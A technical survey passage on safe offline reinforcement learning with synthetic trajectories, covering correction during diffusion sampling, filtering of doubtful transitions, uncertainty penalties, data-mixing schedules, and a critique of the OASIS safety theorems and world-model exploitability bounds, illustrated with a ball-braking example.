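An engineer can guard against physically impossible transitions, such as the braking step in Ball-Circle, at several stages. The generator can correct a transition during denoising, a filter can discard it after generation, and the training procedure can limit its influence on the policy. Each safeguard requires an estimate of what is physically possible, and that estimate usually comes from the same recordings that the synthetic data is based on.

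### Correcting the motion during sampling

OASIS generates a sequence of states and then looks for actions to fit. If no action fits, it is too late to change the states. Balim, Li and Du (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, describe MPDiffuser, which corrects the motion as it removes the noise. It uses two diffusion models. A planner generates states and actions together and steers them toward a target, while a dynamics model takes the actions as given and generates only the states. At each denoising step,

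1. the dynamics model adjusts the states to fit the current actions;
2. the planner removes noise from the states and the actions together.

Suppose the planner's draft shows the ball stopping at the line within one step. The dynamics model moves the later states across the line, where a real ball would go. Because the planner's updates favor low cost, the next one can change the actions so that the ball brakes earlier. Alternating between the two models did better on three hopper datasets than a simpler method that adds their predictions and takes a single step, averaging 102.4 against 98.2.

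To test consistency, Balim and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that must carry a block to a target. They trained each model on 1,000 expert demonstrations and generated trajectories from 250 random starting states. They ran the generated actions in the simulator and measured how far the resulting states were from the generated ones. MPDiffuser's errors were smaller than those of its planner alone and those of Decision Diffuser, which, like OASIS, fills in actions with an inverse dynamics model.

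A third method, D-MPC, was about as consistent as MPDiffuser but completed the task only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for MPDiffuser. A small replay error therefore doesn't show that a trajectory is useful. D-MPC uses its dynamics model only after the planner has proposed actions, so it can use the model to reject a bad plan but not to improve it.

Another test of MPDiffuser shows why consistency matters more when a program selects among samples. A pendulum had to balance upright without exceeding a speed limit, and the program chose the best-looking trajectory from several generated candidates. With the planner alone, the success rate rose from 62% with one candidate to 91% with eight, then fell to 66% with 64, because a larger set is more likely to include an impossible trajectory that looks excellent. The full MPDiffuser method succeeded 93% of the time with eight candidates and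 91% with 64.

Balim and colleagues use MPDiffuser to choose actions while the robot is running, not to make training data. Its sampling procedure could do both, but its corrections are only as good as the dynamics model. A planner trained on the hopper's medium-expert data scored 70.3 when paired with a dynamics model trained on the medium-replay data. The score was 98.2 when both models were trained on the medium-replay data. The dynamics model's training data included no expert-speed movement, so the model probably pulled the planner's fast trajectories toward slower ones. A dynamics model trained on timid driving could likewise slow down a fast approach that is physically possible.

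### Discarding doubtful transitions

Filtering works with any generator. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, apply three tests to transitions from a learned dynamics model. Their method, MoReBRAC, keeps a transition only if it passes all of them:

- **Closeness to the data.** A variational autoencoder trained on the recordings scores how well the state and action fit them.
- **Stability.** The program changes the state and action slightly and measures how much the predicted next state varies.
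- **Confidence.** The program runs the dynamics model three times, each time switching off a different random part of the network, and compares the predictions.

If a transition is extremely unlike the data, the program also abandons the rest of that simulated path. Each test has its own threshold, but Agand and Chen give no values. Their text describes discarding transitions with closeness scores below the threshold, whereas their algorithm discards those above it. The text probably refers to a score that rises with familiarity, and the algorithm to a loss that falls with it. Anyone rebuilding the method has to check the direction, because the wrong one would keep the least familiar transitions.

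The table shows MoReBRAC's average scores on the D4RL robots with one part removed at a time. The last row shows ReBRAC, the learning algorithm MoReBRAC is based on, trained without synthetic data.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full MoReBRAC | 76.9 |
| No autoencoder | 29.6 |
| No reward penalty for unfamiliar transitions | 66.7 |
| No confidence test | 72.6 |
| No stability test | 75.3 |
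| ReBRAC, recordings only | 76.3 |

The autoencoder also determines when to abandon a path and how large the reward penalty is, so the drop to 29.6 probably reflects the loss of more than one filter. Still, compared with using no synthetic data, well-checked data was barely better and poorly checked data was far worse, so the main benefit of the checks here was to prevent damage.

MoReBRAC had its biggest advantage over ReBRAC on recordings of random actions, where it averaged 23.0 against 18.7. But its dynamics model was trained on expert, medium and random recordings together, which gave MoReBRAC information that ReBRAC lacked. On expert data, MoReBRAC scored 102.4, below ReBRAC's 106.1.

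A closeness test also rejects correct but unfamiliar behaviour. If nobody recorded hard braking near the line, an accurate synthetic example of it may fail the test. Agand and Chen acknowledge that their method in effect interpolates within the recorded data and can't recover a feature of the environment that the recordings missed.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, filter whole trajectories. They generate data for one task and then let the robot continue learning by trial and error in a related one. A simulated trajectory enters the dataset only if

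average uncertainty ≤ u_th and reward return ≥ J_th

where the uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models and the user sets both thresholds. They compared this rule with filtering by return alone, filtering by uncertainty alone and no filtering, and all three alternatives did worse. They explain that return alone admits unreliable trajectories, while uncertainty alone is too conservative.

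For safe learning, the rule would need a third condition on cost. It also averages uncertainty over a stretch, which can hide a single very uncertain transition. Suppose 30 of a stretch's 31 transitions have an uncertainty of 0.1, and the impossible braking step has an uncertainty of 3. The average is 0.19, so the stretch passes a threshold of 0.2. A limit on the highest uncertainty in the stretch would catch the braking step.

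The third filter tests whether data fits a changed environment. In *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a million transitions from an ordinary simulator but only 5,000 from one with altered gravity or friction. Their diffusion model learns from the large dataset, and an *energy function*, a score that is lower for better trajectories, steers its samples toward the altered physics and higher returns. Two classifiers then help to judge the results. One sees the state, action and next state, the other sees only the state and action, and each estimates the odds that its input came from the altered environment. The fit of a transition is

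log odds(s, a, s′) − log odds(s, a)

The subtraction removes any preference for states and actions that are merely common in the small dataset, so the result measures only how well the next state fits the altered physics. The program keeps the 10% of trajectories that fit best, then keeps the half of those with the highest predicted return.

Yang and colleagues also varied how much the filter kept. On four halfcheetah tasks, with gravity or friction halved or doubled, the average score was 36.4 when they kept the best tenth and 23.3 when they kept everything. But the score did not always fall steadily as the filter kept more. With friction halved, it was 52.1 with the best tenth, 26.2 with the best fifth and 34.2 with no filtering. They found this by testing the policies in the simulator. An engineer with only recordings would have to choose a threshold without knowing whether it would raise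 or lower the score.

All three filters rely on learned judgements, so they can make the same mistakes as the generator. This happened with the uncertainty filters that inherited a training fault from MBPO's model.

### Short paths and penalties for uncertainty

Short rollouts limit how much a dynamics model's errors can build up. If every step adds an error of 1 centimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 6 centimetres after five steps and 1.6 metres after 30. But stopping early also creates edge-of-reach states, which appear only at the end of rollouts, so training uses their estimated values but never corrects them.

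Another safeguard is to make uncertain transitions less attractive during training. The usual rule subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − ω · u(s, a)

Here u is the uncertainty of the dynamics model and ω sets the strength of the penalty. Kim and Sreenath show when this makes a return estimate trustworthy. Suppose the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is never more than u, and moving a state by one unit changes its true future return by at most L. One mistaken prediction can then change the return by at most L · u. Adding up these errors along the simulated path gives

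true return ≥ average of Σ (r − ω · u), for any ω ≥ L

A policy that scores well on the penalised reward must therefore do at least that well in reality.

The same steps work in the other direction for cost. If L now limits how fast the future *cost* can change, then

true cost ≤ average of Σ (c + ω · u)

So the corresponding rule for cost is to *add* the penalty. A penalty on reward can discourage an uncertain action without correcting its predicted cost.

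Suppose a ball can brake early or late each time it approaches the line. Early braking is common in the recordings. Because of the false transition described earlier, the model predicts that the ball will stop in time even if it brakes late.

| | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 12 | 20 |
| Predicted cost | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 | 6 |
| True cost | 1 | 12 |

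BCQ-Lag chooses the action with the higher value of reward − λ × cost. Suppose λ starts at 0.5. With no uncertainty penalty, late braking scores 19.5 and the other action scores 11.5, so BCQ-Lag chooses late braking. Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward, with ω = 1, lowers the scores to 13.5 and 11, which doesn't change the choice. Adding the uncertainty to the cost instead, with ω = 2, gives the same scores, because λ halves the effect of the cost.

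Penalizing reward and penalizing cost have different effects when the algorithm updates λ. Suppose the ball approaches the line eight times per episode and the cost limit is 20. With the penalty on reward, the predicted cost of braking late every time is still 8, which is below the limit, so λ falls and the policy never changes. With the penalty on cost, each late braking counts as 1 + 2 × 6 = 13, for a total of 104, and λ rises. At λ = 1, early braking scores 12 − 2 = 10 and late braking scores 20 − 13 = 7, so the policy brakes early. A larger penalty on reward would also have made the policy brake early, but the cost estimate would have stayed wrong.

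How well this works depends on u and ω. In practice, u is the disagreement within an ensemble, which can be small when all the models make the same mistake. The bound also assumes that future cost changes gradually with the state. At a boundary line, moving the ball by a millimetre can change the cost by 1 or more, so the bound may require a very large ω near the line, where it is most needed. PROCO's worst-case critic doesn't require choosing ω, but at least one model must still predict the danger.

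Uncertainty penalties can also discourage careful actions. These actions are rare in a tempting dataset, so the dynamics model is least certain about them. Adding a large penalty to the predicted cost could then make every policy seem to break the limit.

MoReBRAC uses a different penalty, which divides the reward by a number that grows as the transition becomes less familiar. This works for positive rewards, but dividing a reward of −4 by 2 gives −2, which makes a bad transition look better. Dividing cost in the same way would make unfamiliar actions look safer.

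A safety rule can also use uncertainty more directly. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an uncertainty-aware dynamics model to train a separate filter on the policy's actions. The filter combines certainty with *viability*, which means that the system can stay safe from its current state. The method is for learning by trial and error, where new experience can reduce the uncertainty.

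### What the policy should stay close to

Behaviour regularisation normally protects a policy from untested actions by keeping it close to the training data. When that data is synthetic, regularisation can also keep the policy close to actions that only look safe because of errors in the data. If the data includes full braking at the line, BCQ-Lag's generative model will propose full braking there, and the critic will rate it as safe because it learned from the same false transitions.

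In experiments by Yang and colleagues, systematically wrong synthetic data made policies much worse. On 16 halfcheetah and walker tasks with altered physics, policies trained on only the 5,000 real transitions had an average score of 46.0. Adding trajectories from an unguided diffusion model, which had learned mostly from the unaltered simulator, cut the average to 18.5 and lowered the score on every task. Adding their guided and filtered trajectories instead raised the average to 51.7. The learning algorithm, IQL, imitates the better actions in its data, so misleading trajectories affect the policy directly.

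The real transitions remained in the training data throughout, so including some real data is not enough. But without any, nothing in the training data would contradict the artefacts. The anchor should therefore include a large enough share of real data to affect training.

On a tempting dataset, a rule that keeps actions near the data pulls the policy back toward reckless driving. One way around this is to train the critics on all the real transitions, but apply the rule using only the better-behaved recordings and the synthetic data that passed the checks. The critics can still learn from a reckless lap because it accurately shows what happens when a ball reaches the line at high speed, even though it is a bad example of how to drive.

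A result from Balim and colleagues supports this division. They trained the planner for the robot arm only on expert demonstrations, but trained the dynamics model on up to 10,000 extra trajectories of random actions. The success rate rose from 75% to 86%, although random actions are useless as examples of how to move a block. The planner had no cost limit, so the idea still needs to be tested in safe learning.

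### How much synthetic data to mix in

The simplest mixing rule uses fixed shares. MoReBRAC first trains only on recordings and then draws, for example, 60% of each batch from the recordings, 30% from the synthetic data and 10% from a store of transitions with unusually high or low rewards. Dropping this schedule lowered its score by about two points.

WorldSample varies the share during training, and its tests use a real robot arm. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample* (a different group from the one behind PROCO), start with 20 human demonstrations of each task. The robot then practises while a person steps in when necessary, and a video model generates extra experience in parallel:

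1. The program takes a stretch of real robot movement, multiplies its actions by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, and adds a little noise.
2. Starting from the real camera image, the video model predicts what the cameras would see if the robot made these altered movements.
3. A reward model labels the result a success or a failure.
4. The program adds a controlled mixture of successes and failures to the training data.

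Successes are rare early in training, so synthetic ones help the critic learn which actions lead to the goal. But a critic that saw mostly synthetic successes would overrate actions that only look successful in the generated video. The program therefore balances synthetic and real data so that the synthetic data doesn't shift the critic's estimates too far from those on real data.

The synthetic share depends on the policy's *entropy* H, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices among different actions. The rule is essentially

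share = 0.3 / (1 + b · Hᵖ)

where b and p are constants, although the program uses a straight-line approximation. With b and p both equal to 1, the share is 10% at H = 2 and 20% at H = 0.5, and it approaches 30% as H approaches zero. The policy thus trains mostly on real data while it is undecided and uses more synthetic data as it becomes certain.

On five tasks, including inserting a block into a hole and sorting objects, WorldSample succeeded 82% of the time on average. HIL-SERL, which uses the same kind of learning without synthetic data, succeeded 56% of the time and used more than twice as many training steps. WMPO, which was trained entirely in the same video model, succeeded 69% of the time. In this comparison, adding synthetic data to real experience worked better than replacing real experience with it.

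Tests on the insertion task compare the two parts of the mixing rule.

| Version | Success rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full WorldSample | 95% | 10,000 |
| Balanced outcomes, no schedule | 61% | 18,000 |
| Schedule, no balancing | 76% | 12,000 |
| Neither | 86% | 32,000 |
| No synthetic data | 63% | 40,000 |

Removing only one half of the rule, whichever half it was, did more harm than removing both. The version with neither half trained for much longer, which may explain its higher success rate. The version with the full rule learned fastest, but the table covers only one task and the amounts of training differ too much to show how much each half contributes.

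Xue, Xu and colleagues justify the schedule by arguing that the bias from synthetic data vanishes as the policy becomes certain. This argument is also questionable, because their formula for the bias simply includes H as a factor, and the share of synthetic data is highest when H is near zero. If false transitions have made a policy wrongly certain that late braking is safe, the schedule would give it more of them. The schedule may work on the robot because the video model keeps improving as new recordings arrive, which doesn't happen in offline learning.

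WOMBET instead starts training its policy with a larger share of model-generated data and reduces that share as the critic's prediction errors on recent real transitions shrink. In Kim and Sreenath's tests, this rule learned faster and reached higher returns than a fixed half-and-half mixture. Each schedule suits the method's starting point. WOMBET starts with a dataset that has already passed its filters and gradually replaces it with real experience, whereas WorldSample starts with a video model trained on very little data of the robot moving.

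An offline learner gains no real experience during training, so neither schedule carries over directly. It could still calculate H or the critic's errors on the recordings, but neither measures whether the synthetic transitions are accurate. A modest fixed share of synthetic data is easier to justify unless a separate check supports a larger one. Balancing outcomes is easier to adapt. A version for safe reinforcement learning would pair trajectories that stay within the cost limit with ones that exceed it from similar starting states, so that the critic can learn which actions determine whether the limit is exceeded.

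### Tests to run before training

**Replaying the data in a simulator can reveal errors.** The program sets the simulator to a generated state, applies the generated action and compares the resulting state with the generated next state. This would expose the false braking step, because the simulated ball would still be moving much faster than the generated one. Resetting the simulator before each transition shows which transitions are faulty. Running a whole stretch without resetting, as Balim and colleagues did, shows whether small errors add up. In another of their tests, a simulated car had to reach a goal by following a complete generated plan without corrections. It succeeded 95% of the time with MPDiffuser's plans and 42% with Decision Diffuser's.

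Replay can't detect differences between the simulator and the real machine, or useful trajectories that are missing from the data. If an accurate, fast simulator exists, an engineer may prefer to train the policy there without the generator.

**Predicting held-out transitions.** Without a simulator, the engineer can keep some recordings out of training and test the learned models on them. These should be whole episodes, because neighbouring transitions are so alike that a random split makes the test too easy. Xue, Xu and colleagues gave their video model the actions from held-out robot movements and compared its predictions with the real video. On a standard measure of image similarity, a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations scored 10.3 decibels, and one fine-tuned on the robot's own attempts scored 28.4. They attribute the better score to the variety of those attempts, which included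 failures and recoveries.

Held-out recordings come from the same behaviour as the training data, so they are a weak test of the new behaviour the generator is supposed to add. Image similarity can also miss small position errors, because a gripper that misses its target by a few millimetres changes only a few pixels.

One way to check synthetic data is to compare the requested cost with the achieved cost. The achieved cost should come from replay or from the exact cost rule, not from a learned cost model, which the OASIS test used. An average can hide individual misses, so the most useful number is the share of stretches whose achieved cost exceeds the requested cost.

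If nobody can write down the cost rule, people can label a sample of the data instead. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) describes such a check for recorded trajectories. A learned score ranks the trajectories by safety, and people label 200 chosen at random by whether they exceeded the cost limit. The method then tests whether at most a quarter of the top-ranked trajectories are unsafe. It starts with the top 15%, which would contain about 30 of the labelled trajectories, and this selection passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. If it passes, the method tries larger selections until one fails. The chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10%.

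If even the strictest selection fails, the method does not certify the data. It certified the data for only four of 15 benchmark tasks, although policies that imitated its selections met the cost limit on 12. Haroon and Fleming stress that the guarantee covers the dataset, not the policy. For synthetic data, the labels would also have to reflect what would really happen. A person shown the false braking step would label it safe because the ball appears to stay inside the line, and without replay the exact cost rule would mislabel it too.

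A cost model's errors near the safety boundary should be measured separately, because overall accuracy can hide them. If a model labels 10,000 test transitions and its only mistakes are on half of the 100 closest to the boundary, its overall accuracy is still 99.5%. Missed violations and false alarms also need separate error rates, because a missed violation is dangerous, while a false alarm only makes the policy more cautious.

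"Close" should depend on speed as well as distance. A ball moving at 3 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.9 metres to stop, so its critical region starts 0.9 metres before the line. Testing only a narrow strip along the line would miss many of the infeasible states.

Finding enough real examples is difficult. Even if a model makes no mistakes on 60 independent transitions near the boundary, the engineer can only be about 95% confident that its error rate there is below 5%. Data from timid behavior may not include 60 such transitions, and data from reckless behavior may include many boundary crossings but hardly any successful stops.

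## What the mathematics guarantees

Checks on a sample of synthetic data can miss the few transitions near a boundary that determine whether a policy is safe. A proof could cover all of them. Yao and colleagues present two theorems about OASIS as a guarantee that the trained policy is safe, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful at a typical discount factor, and one step in its proof is false. A more general result from 2026 shows that almost any imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It also bounds how much worse the wrongly preferred policy can be.

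### The two OASIS theorems

Both theorems compare distributions over states and actions. The distribution d*(s, a) gives the share of time that the best safe policy π* spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The corresponding distribution in the generated data is d_g(s, a). The *total variation distance* D_TV between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

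The first theorem limits the distance between the generated data and the best safe behaviour:

D_TV(d_g, d*) ≤ Õ(ε_score · √K) + √(ε_inv / 2) + C

K is the number of denoising steps, and Õ hides constant factors and logarithms. The other terms are:

- ε_score, the error in the generator's score. Yao and colleagues assume that for some target cost and reward, the score of the generated states is this close to the score of the states that π* visits.
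- ε_inv, a limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions that the inverse dynamics model supplies and those that π* would take.
- C, a constant that depends on d*, on K and on how sharply the score of d* can change.

The second theorem concerns the policy trained on this data. It adds ε_reg, which limits how far the policy's actions diverge from the generated ones:

expected cost − κ ≤ 2C_max / (1 − γ) × [Õ(ε_score · √K) + √(ε_inv / 2) + √(ε_reg / 2) + C]

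Here C_max is the largest possible cost of one step. The reasoning is that if the data resembles the best safe policy and the trained policy resembles the data, the trained policy should incur about the same cost as the best safe policy, whose cost is within the limit.

### Putting numbers in

In Ball-Circle, C_max is 1, and with γ = 0.99 the factor in front of the brackets is 200. But the total discounted cost can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the ball is out of bounds on every step forever. So once the errors in the brackets add up to 0.5, the bound only rules out costs that were already impossible. With a cost limit of 20 and an episode of 200 steps, this happens at about 0.33.

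To guarantee an excess of less than 5, the errors must add up to less than 0.025. If the inverse dynamics model is the only source of error, ε_inv must be below 0.00125. When the model and the best policy choose actions from bell curves of the same width, this means the centres must differ by less than 5% of a standard deviation. Nobody can check whether the errors are this small, because measuring ε_inv or ε_score requires the best safe policy, and anyone who already had that policy wouldn't need the data.

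The bound also applies to discounted cost, whereas the benchmark scores are plain sums. A ball that spends the last 40 of its 200 steps out of bounds has a cost return of 40, twice the limit, but a discounted cost of only 6.6. A policy could therefore stay within the theorem's cost limit and still fail the test that Yao and colleagues use in their experiments.

### An assumption that does most of the work

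The first theorem rests on a general result about diffusion models. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion*, proved that a diffusion model with an accurate score produces samples close to the distribution its training examples came from. Assuming an accurate score is natural there, because the training loss measures exactly the error in the score.

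Yao and colleagues replace that distribution with d*. Their generator learns from the recordings, which in a tempting dataset come mostly from reckless policies, so a low training loss shows that it has learned the recorded behaviour but doesn't measure its distance from the best safe policy. If the best safe policy depends on braking hard at the line and no recording contains this, ε_score can stay large however long the training lasts. The proof assumes that a low-cost, high-reward target turns reckless recordings into good safe behaviour, which is the main thing one would want a theorem about OASIS to establish.

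The assumption is also only that a suitable target exists, which doesn't help the user find one. In practice, OASIS generates data for three different cost targets. Even if one of them is perfect, the two thirds of the data generated for the others may look quite different, so the distance between the mixture and d* could be as large as two thirds.

Finally, the first theorem doesn't show that the generated data is closer to d* than the recordings were. Yao and colleagues conclude that OASIS can bring the data into a "bounded neighborhood" of the best distribution, but since D_TV never exceeds 1, every dataset is in such a neighbourhood. To show an improvement, they would need to compare the bound with the original recordings' distance from d*.

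### A step that fails

The second theorem depends on an inequality for the difference in cost between a trained policy π and the best safe policy:

difference in cost ≤ 2C_max / (1 − γ) × [D_TV(states in the data, states of π*) + average D_TV(π, π*)]

The average is over the states that π* visits. A correct derivation produces the same formula, but with the trained policy's states in place of the states in the data. Yao and colleagues justify using the data's states by stating that the trained policy's state distribution is generally "in between" those of the data and of π*. They give no proof, and the claim is false in some simple cases.

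Suppose a robot drives along a road beside a ditch. The road costs nothing, but the ditch costs 1 on every step, and the robot can't get out. The best policy never enters the ditch, and the generated data matches it perfectly. The trained policy differs only in having a 1% chance of steering into the ditch on each step. The data and the best policy visit the same states, so the first distance is 0, and the second is 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the inequality limits the extra cost to 200 × 0.01 = 2. The actual discounted cost is about 50, because the robot soon enters the ditch and stays there. The trained policy's state distribution doesn't lie between those of the data and the best policy, since both give the ditch a probability of zero.

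Small mistakes ordinarily build up this way. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020), which Yao and colleagues cite for the inequality, shows that the distance between the states two policies visit is at most γ / (1 − γ) times the average distance between their actions, which is 99 times at γ = 0.99. The loss from imperfect imitation can then grow with 1 / (1 − γ)², and an example in the paper shows that no better rate is possible in the worst case.

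### Where the policy has to match the data

Another step changes the states over which the proof averages. Yao and colleagues assume that the trained policy stays close to the generated actions in the generated states, then use this closeness in the states that π* visits. If the generator produces few states near the line, a policy can match the data almost perfectly on average and still take any action there.

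This gap is easy to close. The distance D_TV between two policies' actions is never more than 1, so moving the average from one set of states to the other adds at most the distance between the two sets. Putting both corrections together gives

expected cost − κ ≤ C_max / (1 − γ)² × [D_TV(generated states, states of π*) + √(ε_inv / 2) + √(ε_reg / 2)]

The factor of 2 is unnecessary because costs are never negative. The same kinds of error matter as before, but they are now multiplied by 10,000 instead of 200. To guarantee an excess below 5, the errors must add up to less than 0.0005, and the bound guarantees nothing once they reach 0.01.

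Wrong cost labels matter only through ε_reg, because a policy must depart from the generated actions to exploit a false label. Yao and colleagues assume that some ε_reg exists, which is much weaker than assuming it is small.

### A constant that doesn't go away

If the score, the actions and the imitation were all perfect, the second theorem would still allow an excess cost of 200 × C. To see how large C is, one has to go back to the theorem by Chen and colleagues, which bounds the distance between the samples and the real distribution by roughly

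√KL · e⁻ᵀ + (L√(d·h) + L·m·h) · √T + ε_score · √T

T is the total noising time and h is the size of each denoising step. KL measures how far the real distribution is from pure noise, d is how many numbers make up an example, m is the typical size of an example, and L, which is at least 1, limits how sharply the score can change. The first term comes from starting with pure noise when a trace of the data should remain. The middle term comes from removing noise in separate steps instead of continuously, and shrinks as the steps get smaller.

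Yao and colleagues replace T with K, the number of steps, and leave out h, so the middle term becomes L(√d + m) · √K. For a single Ball-Circle state, with d = 8, K = 20 and L = 1, this term is at least √8 × √20 ≈ 12.6, up to an unstated constant factor, but the distance being bounded can't exceed 1. The term also grows with the number of denoising steps, whereas in the original theorem, taking four times as many steps over the same noising time would halve the term's main part.

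Restoring h would let the constant shrink, but very slowly. Under the original theorem, it takes about L²d / ε² steps to reach a distance of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the same d and L, a distance of 0.01 would take about 80,000 steps, while OASIS uses 20. In experiments on Ball-Circle and Ball-Run, policies stayed within the cost limit whether the generator used 10, 20 or 40 steps. The theorem's worst case is evidently far from what happens in these tasks, so the bound can't explain why OASIS works when it does.

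Total variation distance has a deeper problem. OASIS generates sequences of 32 states with 8 numbers each, or 256 numbers in total. If the physics isn't random, the 8 numbers of the first state and the 62 numbers of the 31 actions determine the rest, so real sequences lie on a surface with at most 70 dimensions. A diffusion model's samples fall slightly off this surface. Chen and colleagues point out that the total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, however close the samples are to the surface. They prove a separate guarantee for such data, based on how far the samples would have to move to match the real ones. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem only by applying the theorem as if the model generated single states.

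The NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper by Yao and colleagues has the same assumptions and proofs as the July 2024 preprint, so it has the same gaps.

### Two policies in the wrong order

The OASIS theorems compare a trained policy with the best one. A more basic question is whether we can trust a learned model when choosing between any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the first formal definition of model exploitation in these terms, and one of its proofs uses an example like the following.

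A robot earns 1 unit of reward on every step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. It has two ways of walking. In reality, the steady gait never leads to a fall, and the risky gait has a 1% chance of one on every step. A learned model has the two the wrong way round. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are:

| | Steady gait | Risky gait |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 100 | 50.3 |
| In the model | 50.3 | 100 |

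A policy trained in the model will choose the risky gait and earn half the reward it could have, even though the model's predictions for any single step are off by only one percentage point.

In general, let J(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π in reality, and J′(π) its return in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

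This definition adapts one for faulty reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "unhackable" if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. They found this condition very demanding when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies.

### Why exploitation is nearly unavoidable

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is a similar result about learned models. With two exceptions, a model is exploitable if the set of policies contains an *open subset*, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. The exceptions are when every policy earns the same return, either in the model or in reality, and when the model ranks all the policies in the same order as their real returns.

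The proof looks at the effect of such small changes:

1. Suppose that some small change to a policy raises its return in the model and lowers it in reality. The policies before and after the change are then in the wrong order, so the model is exploitable.
2. To avoid this, the two returns must increase in the same direction at every policy in the open subset.
3. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Functions of this kind are rigid enough that agreement in a small region extends to all policies.
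4. The model therefore ranks every pair of policies correctly, which is one of the cases already set aside.

The earlier proof about rewards could not be reused unchanged, because doubling every reward doubles the return, but changing the probability of a fall has a more complicated effect on the return.

The result still holds for the set of good policies, meaning those whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, and for the set of almost deterministic policies. It also applies to behaviour regularisation, at least if the behaviour policy gives every action some probability, because the set of policies close to the behaviour policy then contains an open subset too.

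The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to a rolling ball. It also doesn't cover a short list of policies. An engineer who uses a model to compare three finished policies may well get the right order, although no simple condition is known to guarantee it. Nor does the theorem account for the size of a mistake. Ranking a policy with a return of 80.01 above one with a return of 80.02 counts as exploitation, even though the difference is too small to matter.

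### How far ahead a model can be trusted

A relaxed definition ignores small mistakes. A model is *ε-exploitable* if two policies are in the wrong order by more than ε in both places:

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and J′(π′) − J′(π) > ε

In the walking example, both differences are 49.7, so the model is 5-exploitable but not 50-exploitable.

Ruling out large mistakes requires a limit on how wrong the model's estimate for a single policy can be. The classic result of this kind, the *simulation lemma*, adds up the errors of each step. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, the lemma gives

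|J(π) − J′(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, this is 198, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the reason. The old proof lets the model misplace another 2% of the probability on every step, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They track instead how much of the two distributions still overlaps, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This leads to

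|J(π) − J′(π)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

which is 66 in the same case. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, since some environments reach it exactly.

If two policies are in the wrong order by more than ε in both places, the model's errors for them must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. A model whose error for every policy is at most ε therefore can't be ε-exploitable. Solving for the discount factor at which the bound equals ε gives the *safe horizon*:

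H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε / δ)] / 2

The model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, is at most H. For δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 5,

H = [6 + √(16 + 2000)] / 2 ≈ 25

So a model that is at most 1% wrong per step is safe to this degree up to γ = 0.96. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and δ would have to be about 0.0005. With a less accurate model, the guarantee holds only for a smaller γ, but training the critic with a smaller γ also gives less weight to later harm. At γ = 0.96, a cost 20 steps away gets less than half the weight of an immediate one.

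These bounds are worst cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with the actual mistakes of some small models at γ = 0.9. For a model with δ = 0.64, the largest inversion was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. Another model had a larger δ, 0.81, but its largest inversion was only 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. So δ alone is a poor guide to how much harm a particular model will do.

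### From rankings to a cost limit

The theorems about exploitation involve a single reward, so they only partly cover a cost limit. If cost replaces reward, they imply that almost any imperfect model ranks at least one pair of policies wrongly by cost. They also apply if the multiplier λ is fixed and reward − λ × cost is treated as the reward, but the tolerance then grows with the range of this combined reward. If reward and cost each lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 5, the range is 6, and a horizon that limited mistakes to 5 now limits them only to 30.

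A correct ranking isn't enough to enforce a cost limit. Suppose a model predicts half the true cost of every policy. It ranks the policies correctly, so it isn't exploitable under the definition, but a policy with a true cost of 36 appears to cost 18 and passes a limit of 20. Conversely, a model that reverses the order of two policies with true costs of 3 and 5 is exploitable, even though both policies are safe.

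For a limit, the bound by Lobel and Parr is more useful, because it concerns the value of one policy and allows for wrong labels. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and the cost model is never wrong by more than ε_c, then

|true cost − predicted cost| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_c) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

where both costs are discounted totals. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and exact cost labels, the difference is at most 9. An engineer with a limit of 20 could therefore train the policy to a predicted cost of 11 and be sure of meeting the limit. With ε_c = 0.05, the margin rises from 9 to 13.6. Once δ exceeds about 0.0025, not even a predicted cost of zero is enough.

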